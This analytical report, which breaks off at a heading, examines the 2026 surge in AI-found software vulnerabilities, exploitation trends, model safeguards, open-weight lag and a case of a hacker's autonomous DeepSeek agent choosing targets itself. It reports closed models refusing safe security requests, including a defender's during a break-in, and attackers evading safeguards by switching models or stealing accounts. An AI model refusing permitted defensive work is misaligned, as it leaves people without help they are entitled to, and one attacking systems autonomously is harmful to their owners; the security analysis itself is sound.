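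The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result counts against the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws. But curl may have had few flaws left to find, so the result can't show how the model would compare with older ones on software that has been searched less thoroughly.

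AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, so the small models might not have discovered these flaws unaided. Still, the result suggests that many people could have found similar flaws with cheaper models if they had searched in enough places.

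Epoch was unsure how many more flaws Mythos Preview found than earlier models would have for the same money, but it saw clearer advantages in the model's fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw was. Fewer false alarms can increase the number of published flaws even if the model finds no more of them. A team that can check 100 reports a week confirms 50 flaws if half the reports are wrong, but 90 if only a tenth are.

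### How many flaws can we trace to Glasswing?

On November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard, which covers the open-source part of its work, listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087, including some without outside review, to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629.

Few of these had reached the CVE catalogue. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's records. The curl maintainers had concluded that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

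So Anthropic's own reports didn't produce the surge. Its partners may have contributed much more. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, points out that flaws found by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's records. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw and publishes it under its own name, that flaw counts toward the surge but not toward the 442. Glasswing's contribution is therefore above 0.5%, but the public data can't show how far above.

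According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". This is an expert's estimate rather than a count, since a CVE entry needn't record which tool found the flaw. Increases across several suppliers support the estimate to some extent, because the suppliers are unlikely to have all changed their record-keeping in the same year. In May, VulnCheck's *Signs That AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping Disclosure Volumes* reported year-on-year increases of 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware, 157% for Mozilla and 476% for GitHub, which assigns entries for many open-source projects.

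### Attention can find flaws too

Flaws are easier to find when people know there is something to look for. In October, Dan Lorenc's company learned in confidence that a fix for a flaw in PHP was coming, and it found the flaw independently that night, according to a statement by Lorenc quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company evidently had the means to find the flaw earlier but had not looked in the right place. News that AI has found flaws in well-known software may have a similar but weaker effect, by persuading other people to search similar code.

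New products also attract attention. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software that came out in 2026, about half of them in programs that coordinate agents. Much of this software is new, so these flaws would have added to the total even if nobody had become better at finding them. But they made up less than 3% of Epoch's count through August. A summary of another report, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), advises organisations to plan for growth in the amount of software they run rather than growth in CVE counts.

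### Google's study

According to The Record, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, counted 5,045 published flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Epoch's figures for those months are 4,275 and 12,252. The count therefore roughly doubled by Google's figures and nearly tripled by Epoch's.

Google also found differences in the flaws themselves. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so in this data the AI-found flaws were more often medium risk instead of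 low, but no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

Google thinks the difference largely reflects researchers' choice to point their agents at critical systems. The comparison therefore can't show that AI is better suited to finding dangerous flaws. Google also says public data undercounts the flaws that AI discovered, so some of the flaws counted as "other" were also found by AI.

Google's scale is much stricter than the one behind Epoch's figures. Google labels a flaw high-risk only if an attack would work reliably and face no major obstacle. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, when they made up only 3% of all flaws. In Epoch's data for August, 58% were high or critical. A claim that "serious" flaws reached the thousands may therefore be true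 on Epoch's scale but too high by a factor of 20 on Google's.

### Did attacks follow?

Attackers did exploit more flaws in 2026, and most of the increase came from flaws that already had a patch. The last row of this table is the difference between the first two, which come from Google's study:

| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
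| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Already patched | 2.5 | 7 | +180% |

The zero-day average depends heavily on August, when attackers used 22. In the other seven months it was about 9, hardly more than in 2025. Google suggests attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published demonstrations than discover new flaws. Google describes confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

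Over those eight months, Epoch's monthly count of published flaws was 79% above its 2025 average, so exploitation rose at nearly the same rate as publication. This fits VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws known to be exploited stayed at about 1.4%. Even if that share holds steady, doubling the number of published flaws would double the number exploited.

CISA's list of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of published flaws, which more than doubled in 2026. The list gained 324 entries in 2026 up to November 27, 45% more than the 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) identified 73 flaws that needed urgent repair that month, 14% fewer than in July, although the number of serious CVE entries rose by 30%. The sources disagree about how closely exploitation followed publication, but none of them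 shows exploitation rising much faster than publication. They also count flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw can let attackers into thousands of networks.

When attackers do use a newly published flaw, they can be quick. An AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the flaw became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within seven. The fact that an AI found the flaw doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

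Attackers became fast well before the models of 2026. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects figures from Google and its security firm Mandiant on the average time between a patch and the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. By 2025 it was an estimated −7 days, meaning the first attack typically came before the patch. Most of the fall had happened by 2023, so recent AI models can't have caused that part.

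Patching can still prevent attacks when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit five flaws 20 days before the patch and five others 6 days after it, the average is also −7 days, but anyone who installs patches within 5 days is safe from the second five.

The delay may be much longer for the flaws published in 2026. Verizon found that attackers still relied mostly on flaws several years old, and many of the new flaws had been public for only weeks by December. Only two of the 442 entries credited to Anthropic had led to known attacks, whereas a rate of 1.4% would predict about six. The flaws may have been less useful to criminals, or criminals may have had little time to use them.

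### A rival model 16 days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and started its own programme for trusted partners on May 7. The two models scored similarly on several hacking tests, although the final version of Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend in Epoch's hacking index. Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in that time. More likely, the two companies reached similar levels because they use similar methods, similar hardware and much of the same public code. They may also time their announcements in response to each other, which would make the releases closer together than the research behind them.

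Either Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 might have been enough to start the surge. If Anthropic had cancelled Mythos Preview, people using GPT-5.5 would probably have found many of the same flaws somewhat later. The October PHP flaws came from searches with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that AI caused much of the surge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview caused it.

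### More misuse or more users?

Companies recorded more dangerous misuse of AI while coding agents were becoming popular. Among the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking, for example, the share with at least a medium risk score rose. Better models might have attracted criminals, but ordinary growth and better detection could also have caused the rise.

Suppose 10,000 people use a coding agent, one in 1,000 of them is a criminal, and the company catches a fifth of the criminals, so it records 2 cases. If the number of users grows to 50,000 and the company learns to catch two fifths of the criminals, it will record 20. Recorded misuse has risen tenfold, though the model has not improved and users are no more likely to be criminals.

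Dividing the number of cases by the number of users would remove the effect of user growth. To remove the effect of better detection, a company could run its newest detector over old records, if it still has them, and see how many cases it missed at the time. This is harder for reports that draw on several sources. Google's September report on misuse covers other companies' AI tools as well as its own, so its list of cases can grow just because investigators look in more places.

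### Better tests of cause

To judge whether a model caused a jump in reports, researchers need to know when the flaws were found, and publication dates are a poor guide to that. The dates on which software makers received the reports would be better. Anthropic has taken a useful step by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later check the details against the fingerprint, so the company can't add discoveries after the fact. If other organisations did the same, researchers could chart when flaws were discovered instead of when they were published.

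If AI caused the surge, organisations that used it more should also have found more flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access in October, when it merged Glasswing with another programme and offered three levels of access. Researchers could compare how much each organisation used the models with how many flaws it then reported. Even a close match would not prove that AI caused the increase, because an organisation that expects to find many flaws may buy more AI for that reason.

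Comparing organisations that had early access with those that lacked it gives a rough answer. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the count of serious flaws from Poleg's twenty vendors, which include Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco, rose 5.5-fold. When those flaws are subtracted from Epoch's total, the count for everyone else rose about 2.5-fold, from 1,234 to 3,058, which shows that Glasswing was not the only cause. The larger rise among the vendors is what we would expect if Glasswing had an effect, but the vendors also have more money and staff, and the two sources treat severity ratings slightly differently.

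Empirical Security found a recent acceleration at only 24 of the 100 organisations that publish the most CVE entries, and it criticises analysts who pick a group, add up its figures and declare that AI caused a spike. Epoch's total covers all organisations and also rose more than fourfold, which partly addresses this criticism. But a minority of organisations could account for that rise, and finding out what those 24 did differently would be a good way to learn the cause.

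The most direct test is to give old and new models the same task and the same budget. Anthropic's crash test from April came close. It gave every model the same number of attempts, and Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6. If that ratio held for flaws in ordinary products, and each model cost the same to run, the new model's skill would account for about a twofold rise, and more searching, other models and earlier growth would have to account for the rest of the fivefold increase in Epoch's group. Both assumptions are doubtful, since a crash is not always a serious flaw and newer models may cost more to run. A better experiment would give each model the same amount of money to search the same unpatched software, and have reviewers count the real flaws without knowing which model had reported them.

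## What delays the spread of these abilities to criminals?

Safeguards on closed models and the slower progress of open-weight models delay criminals, but only by months. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave only about 40 organisations access. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well as Mythos Preview's successor in simulated attacks. The delay is shorter for attacks on badly defended networks, because breaking into them doesn't take the best model.

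### From 40 organisations to everyone

A developer can keep a new model from criminals by limiting who may use it. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely. This works only until another company sells a similar model. OpenAI released the similarly capable GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, though with safeguards that block some requests.

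By mid-June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, its first publicly available model in the same class as Mythos. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that findings from Amazon's threat researchers then convinced the Trump administration to put export controls on Fable 5, and that Anthropic shut down access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers.

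CyberScoop adds that older Claude models and open-weight Chinese models could already do what Amazon had described. If so, the shutdown deprived security teams of a useful tool without keeping much from criminals. Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

### When do stronger safeguards apply?

Developers decide in advance which levels of ability, or thresholds, call for extra protection. The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies use some version of two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can complete an entire attack without human help.

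Companies' thresholds differ in their details. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. One of Meta's thresholds concerns an automated break-in at a company network that follows best security practice. The Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as best practice, and that their thresholds mostly leave out highly skilled groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

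In RAND's follow-up test, a coding agent completed three attack chains from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. One developer could call that significant help for novices, while another could object that the targets had no defenders. The common thresholds are too vague to settle which developer is right.

OpenAI assigns its models levels for hacking ability. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach "High", in February. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first to reach "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model at the "Critical" level, given suitable tools and access, can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

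OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly despite its Critical rating, but with stronger protections. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. It also isolated the model more strictly inside the company. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol in both its own tests and outside ones. How soon criminals get the model's full hacking ability therefore depends on how well these protections work.

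### Four kinds of request

Blocking every question about security would make a model useless to defenders, so Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort security requests into four categories. The examples here apply these categories to the shop program.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Write ransomware to lock the shop's files | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Build an exploit for the flaw | Block until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking |
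| Low-risk dual use | Look for flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fix a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

Prohibited requests are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Penetration testers make high-risk requests as part of their daily work, and whether these requests are legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed.

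The boundary between high and low risk moves as other companies' models improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees little harm in it finding flaws they can. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021. A model that could have found it before then would have helped attackers greatly, but today every scanner detects it. When a downloadable model gains a new hacking skill, Anthropic therefore has less reason to block that skill in its own models.

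Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless requests, because a request that looks fairly safe could still be harmful. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose 10,000 people make security requests and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier with a narrow margin stops 80 of the criminals and 198 (2%) of the honest users. A wider margin stops 95 criminals and 1,980 (20%) of the honest users, which is about 119 more honest users for each extra criminal. That may be justified if the model could help the criminal shut down a hospital, but may not be if the criminal could get the same help elsewhere.

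### Checking who is asking

Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by checking users' identities. OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added levels, and users who passed the strictest checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and building exploits. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as a testing accreditation. Anthropic aims to answer them within two weeks but was taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids,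 and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level.

A criminal would have to pass as a real security team or take over an approved account. Account theft is a realistic danger, since the attacker who broke into 14 companies had stolen copies of other people's Claude installations. Anthropic requires approved users to protect their logins and replace access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. It also generally keeps records of what approved users do so it can look for misuse. These rules should make abuse harder, but they don't show how often criminals get through.

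### Refusing attackers without refusing defenders

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten models separate safe requests from risky ones. It used 430 vulnerable programs and asked each model for an analysis of a flaw, a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real, and an exploit. For the shop program, a proof of concept might be an order form that makes the program misbehave, while an exploit would fetch the customers' records.

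Proofs of concept are the hard cases because some are harmless demonstrations and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how little work would remain for an attacker. The researchers counted every analysis and the proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests. The other proofs of concept and all the exploits made 703 risky requests. They then scored each model like this:

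refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores 0.

| Model or rule | Safe requests accepted | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: help with analysis, refuse the rest | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
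| Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

None of the ten models did better than the crude rule in the first row, which ignores how dangerous a proof of concept is. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that counted as safe. Opus 4.8 refused the safer ones more often (93%) than the riskier ones (76%). The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they completed 59 to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

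A perfect score may not be possible, because the experts often disagreed too. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only about half the time, though 82% of the pairs agreed on whether a request was safe or risky. The ratings do seem to reflect how much a proof of concept helps in building an exploit. With proofs of concept rated 4, a DeepSeek model built working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without them. For flaws whose proof of concept was rated 1, no attempt succeeded.

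The benchmark counts refusing a low-risk proof of concept as a mistake, but a company that offers verified access may deliberately refuse such requests from unverified users. Asking users for their reasons is a poor substitute for verification. In a smaller test, Opus 5.5 refused more of the safe requests when the user gave a legitimate reason.

For closed models, filters in the company's service accounted for 99.5% of the recorded refusals, and the models themselves produced only a few.

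Refusals by closed models also hinder defenders who are short of time. During the July break-in, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, but the model refused, according to Forlini. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Criminals who can't get what they want from a closed model can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI estimated the length of that wait in July and again in December. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) also estimates it, using Epoch AI's hacking index.

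| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, single skills | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

The last lag is four months counting to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in October, or five counting to November, when its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. The match with Mythos 5 is approximate. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better.

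AISI's July estimate probably slightly understates the abilities of open-weight models, because AISI made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Results on CyScenarioBench also suggest a short lag. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the benchmark's tasks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has now done so too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

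The lag in hacking is similar to the lag in general ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This is modest evidence that hacking skill follows general ability, since it comes from a single model.

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models can shrink while the difference in their abilities grows. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best closed models can complete doubles every eight months, and open-weight models are eight months behind. The closed models can then complete tasks twice as long as the open-weight models can. If the doubling time falls to four months and the lag to six, the closed models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long, although criminals wait less time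 for any particular ability.

GPT-6 Astra has solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could finish. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This is a projection, and AISI warned in July that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

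For easier targets, much of the delay has already passed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated small company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, about as far as Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. In 41 tests on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so in about half of the tests.

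### Why a download can't be made safe later

Once people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't filter their requests or ban them. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but those refusals depend on parameters that users can download and change. AISI describes such training as often easy to reverse. The developer also can't repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

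In recent tests, two open-weight models had few effective safeguards for criminals to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Some developers of open-weight models have therefore either not tried very hard to prevent their use for hacking, or have tried and failed.

Price is a weak barrier too. An attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A low price per attempt matters less if the attempts fail, and GLM-5.2 got stuck around step 11. Kimi K3.1 Pro does finish some attacks, at about $42 for each successful one, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. If that figure leaves out failed attempts, and seven in ten attempts fail at the same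 cost, each success costs about $140, which few criminals would find too expensive.

### An attacker who settled for DeepSeek

A case from July 2026 shows how blocking can change what an attacker does. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up a DeepSeek model to carry out attacks autonomously. The hacker sent it instructions through a messaging app, and the model chose targets, collected published exploits and tried them.

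The agent's attempts failed. In a session from May, it looked for systems running a program with a known flaw and found one vulnerable machine, but the owner's settings prevented the attack. It then chose on its own to target a more widely used program. It sampled about 100 of more than 25,000 installations in China and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not break into any of them because the pages it needed required a login.

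The hacker did better by hand than with the autonomous agent. The hacker attacked more than 460 targets using one method or the other, and Unit 42 confirmed data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 other systems, all without the agent. The agent also exposed the operation by accidentally putting the hacker's files on the open internet.

The hacker had also tried Western tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. They may therefore have left the hacker with a weaker agent, although a better one might have failed against the same settings.

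The hacker used DeepSeek's own online service, so the attack did not depend on open weights. The company could have filtered requests or closed the account. Developers can fail to use the controls they have, and criminals will notice which developers fail to.

Any delay was short. Forlini reports that less than five months after that session, the hacker who attacked online shops succeeded with agents running on a mix of DeepSeek and Claude models. The two hackers chose different targets and used different software, so the models may not explain the difference. But the use of Claude shows that a closed model's safeguards did not completely stop this hacker from using it.

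### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

The release of Kimi K3 in July started an argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban its competition.

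Amodei replied, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never asked for a ban. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would protect AI companies from competition, he argued, but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
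- acting against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The first two would slow the developers who now release the best open-weight models. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, so preventing it might widen that gap. Preventing distillation would also help Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to look for independent evidence, though not to reject the argument.

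Mandatory testing is harder to enforce. All the open-weight models in the table of lags come from Chinese companies, which an American testing law would not reach unless China cooperated. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks limited cooperation is possible, at least on biological weapons.

The main factual disagreement is about who gains more from wide access. The letter's signatories say it helps defenders more than attackers and makes safeguards easier to develop. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants each release to depend on test results. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories, since an open-weight model helped a defender after a closed model refused. But verified access to a closed model might also have solved the problem. AISI's point about recalls supports Amodei, because a government can reverse an unnecessary restriction but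 not the release of a dangerous model.

October's wave of serious flaws made at least one defender of open models reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. But he also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet's software. Closed models found that month's PHP flaws, so those flaws provide little evidence about open-weight models.

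### "Not years, it is months"

On June 22, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected the best AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

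The agencies did not say exactly what would happen within months, so the warning is hard to test. CyberScoop took it to mean that the hacking abilities of models such as Fable 5 would be broadly available within the year. That prediction held up well. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months later, and the model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn in the month of the warning. CyberScoop had said that open models usually lag by six to eight months, so the forecast mostly required that pattern to continue.

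The agencies also warned that AI was making attacks faster and lowering barriers for criminals. The autumn's attacks on online shops and OpenCode fit that description, as does exploit_agent, the system that turned new patches into attacks. These cases don't show how much total crime rose, but they do support the agencies' mostly old advice to install patches faster, replace unsupported systems, limit what is exposed to the internet and strengthen logins. Settings and login requirements, for example, stopped the DeepSeek agent in May.

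## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

AI probably helps defenders more when a single fix reaches every user quickly, as with a browser that updates itself, and attackers more when thousands of owners each have to install the fix. Models have made finding flaws fast and cheap for both sides, but people still take weeks or months to write and install the fixes.

### Why defenders might gain more

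The company that makes the shop program has its source code. Unless that code is public, a thief has only the finished program and must first work out how it functions. The company can also have a model search each new version before release. If the model finds the flaw then, no shop has to install a fix. For this reason, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by an AI policy think tank, describes prevention during development as the most effective long-term measure.

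Defenders who search first also leave less for attackers to find. Suppose the shop program has 100 flaws and a thief's search has a 5% chance of finding each one. The thief is almost certain to find at least one. If the company removes 90 of the flaws first, the thief's chance falls to 40%. It may fall further if both sides use the same model, because the ten remaining flaws are ones the model tends to miss.

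AI could also make penetration testing affordable for more organisations. IAPS describes such tests as prohibitively expensive for many defenders today.

### Why attackers might gain more

In the same example, the company did 90% of the work and the thief still had a 40% chance, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Shops that use the program also have to test each update in case it breaks something else, and then install it. A hospital may not be able to switch off a system for long enough to do this. In a 2024 survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of 150 organisations with industrial systems installed patches at least monthly. Almost half said they lacked the staff or expertise, and about as many worried about downtime. Industrial equipment is an extreme case, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary office computers.

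Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can use it to work out what the flaw was and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. The automated system that Google found in November did this.

Finding more vulnerabilities can leave some system owners worse off, even if defenders find all of them. A company that receives 30 fixes a month but can install only 20 falls ten further behind every month, and attackers can study all 30 fixes.

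### Hours to exploit, weeks to patch

According to IAPS, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The size of this fall is uncertain. IAPS describes the end point in one place as a working exploit and in another as confirmed exploitation, and either can come long before the other. The figures from Google and Mandiant start at only 63 days in 2018–19. If the IAPS averages group flaws by year of disclosure, some of the fall comes from the method, because a flaw disclosed in January 2026 could have a delay of at most four months by April, while one from 2018 could have a delay of eight years. Both sets of figures still show that attackers have become much faster.

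The best general figure for patching time is Verizon's median of 43 days, which covers flaws that attackers were already known to be using. The table below combines the two times, on the assumption that owners patch at a steady rate, so that half of the machines still unpatched get the fix in each median period.

| Median time to patch | First exploit after | Machines patched by then | Average time a machine is exposed |
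|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 23 days | 31% | 43 days |
| 43 days | 20 hours | 1% | 61 days |
| 21.5 days | 20 hours | 3% | 30 days |
| 7 days | 20 hours | 8% | 9 days |

Attackers have already gained most of what they can from speed alone. With a median patch time of 43 days, average exposure would rise only from 61 to 62 days even if every exploit appeared at disclosure. System owners have much more to gain, since cutting that median to a week would reduce average exposure by 85%.

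That helps against criminals who work through their targets over weeks, like the hacker who attacked online shops. It helps much less against someone who can attack every machine on the first day, when even the fastest owners in the table have patched only 8%. The averages also leave out machines that never get the fix.

### Exploits for about $2,000 each

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives the results from Anthropic's June 2026 report on how well Mythos Preview could turn published fixes into exploits. The researchers chose flaws disclosed in January and February, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned about them in training.

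| Software | Flaws or patches tested | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel | 21 (the model caused a crash with 18) | 8 |
| Firefox | 18 | 8 |

The model produced its first demonstration against Windows in 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours. The eight cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. An attacker pays for an exploit once and can then use it on every unpatched machine, so across 1,000 machines it costs about $2 per machine.

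This is strong evidence that a patch can lead to an exploit within a working day, but not that it usually will, because the model failed to build an exploit for more than half of the patches. The Windows exploits also give more control to someone who already has access to the machine, so an attacker would still need another way to get in.

Defenders could use the same ability to decide which patches to install first. A shop's technician with 39 patches to install would like to know which ones a model can turn into an exploit for $2,000. The software's maker could run that test before publishing the patches, although a failed attempt would not prove a flaw was harmless.

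### A flaw that PHP's developers already knew about

The PHP emergency of October 2026 was the most public test so far of whether AI helps defenders first. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the flaws were discovered.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of one of the two flaws. |
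| July 30, 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. |
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI independently report that attackers could use the flaw to take control of servers. |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws on a decoy server. |
| October 20 | Word of the flaws leaks. |
| October 21 | PHP releases the fixes. |
| October 26 | CISA adds both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. |

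In 2024 the developers suspected the flaw might be dangerous, but nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team could not agree on which to use. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". For this flaw, the AI-assisted audits mainly proved that a known weakness was dangerous, and fixing it then became the top priority.

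Calif reported the flaw 12 days after starting its audit. Repairing it and preparing to release the fix took another 71 days, with several people working full time and eventually through weekends. The security company Wiz reported the same underlying problem on August 24. Since three teams found it within two weeks, an attacker with similar tools could plausibly have found it too.

### The leak

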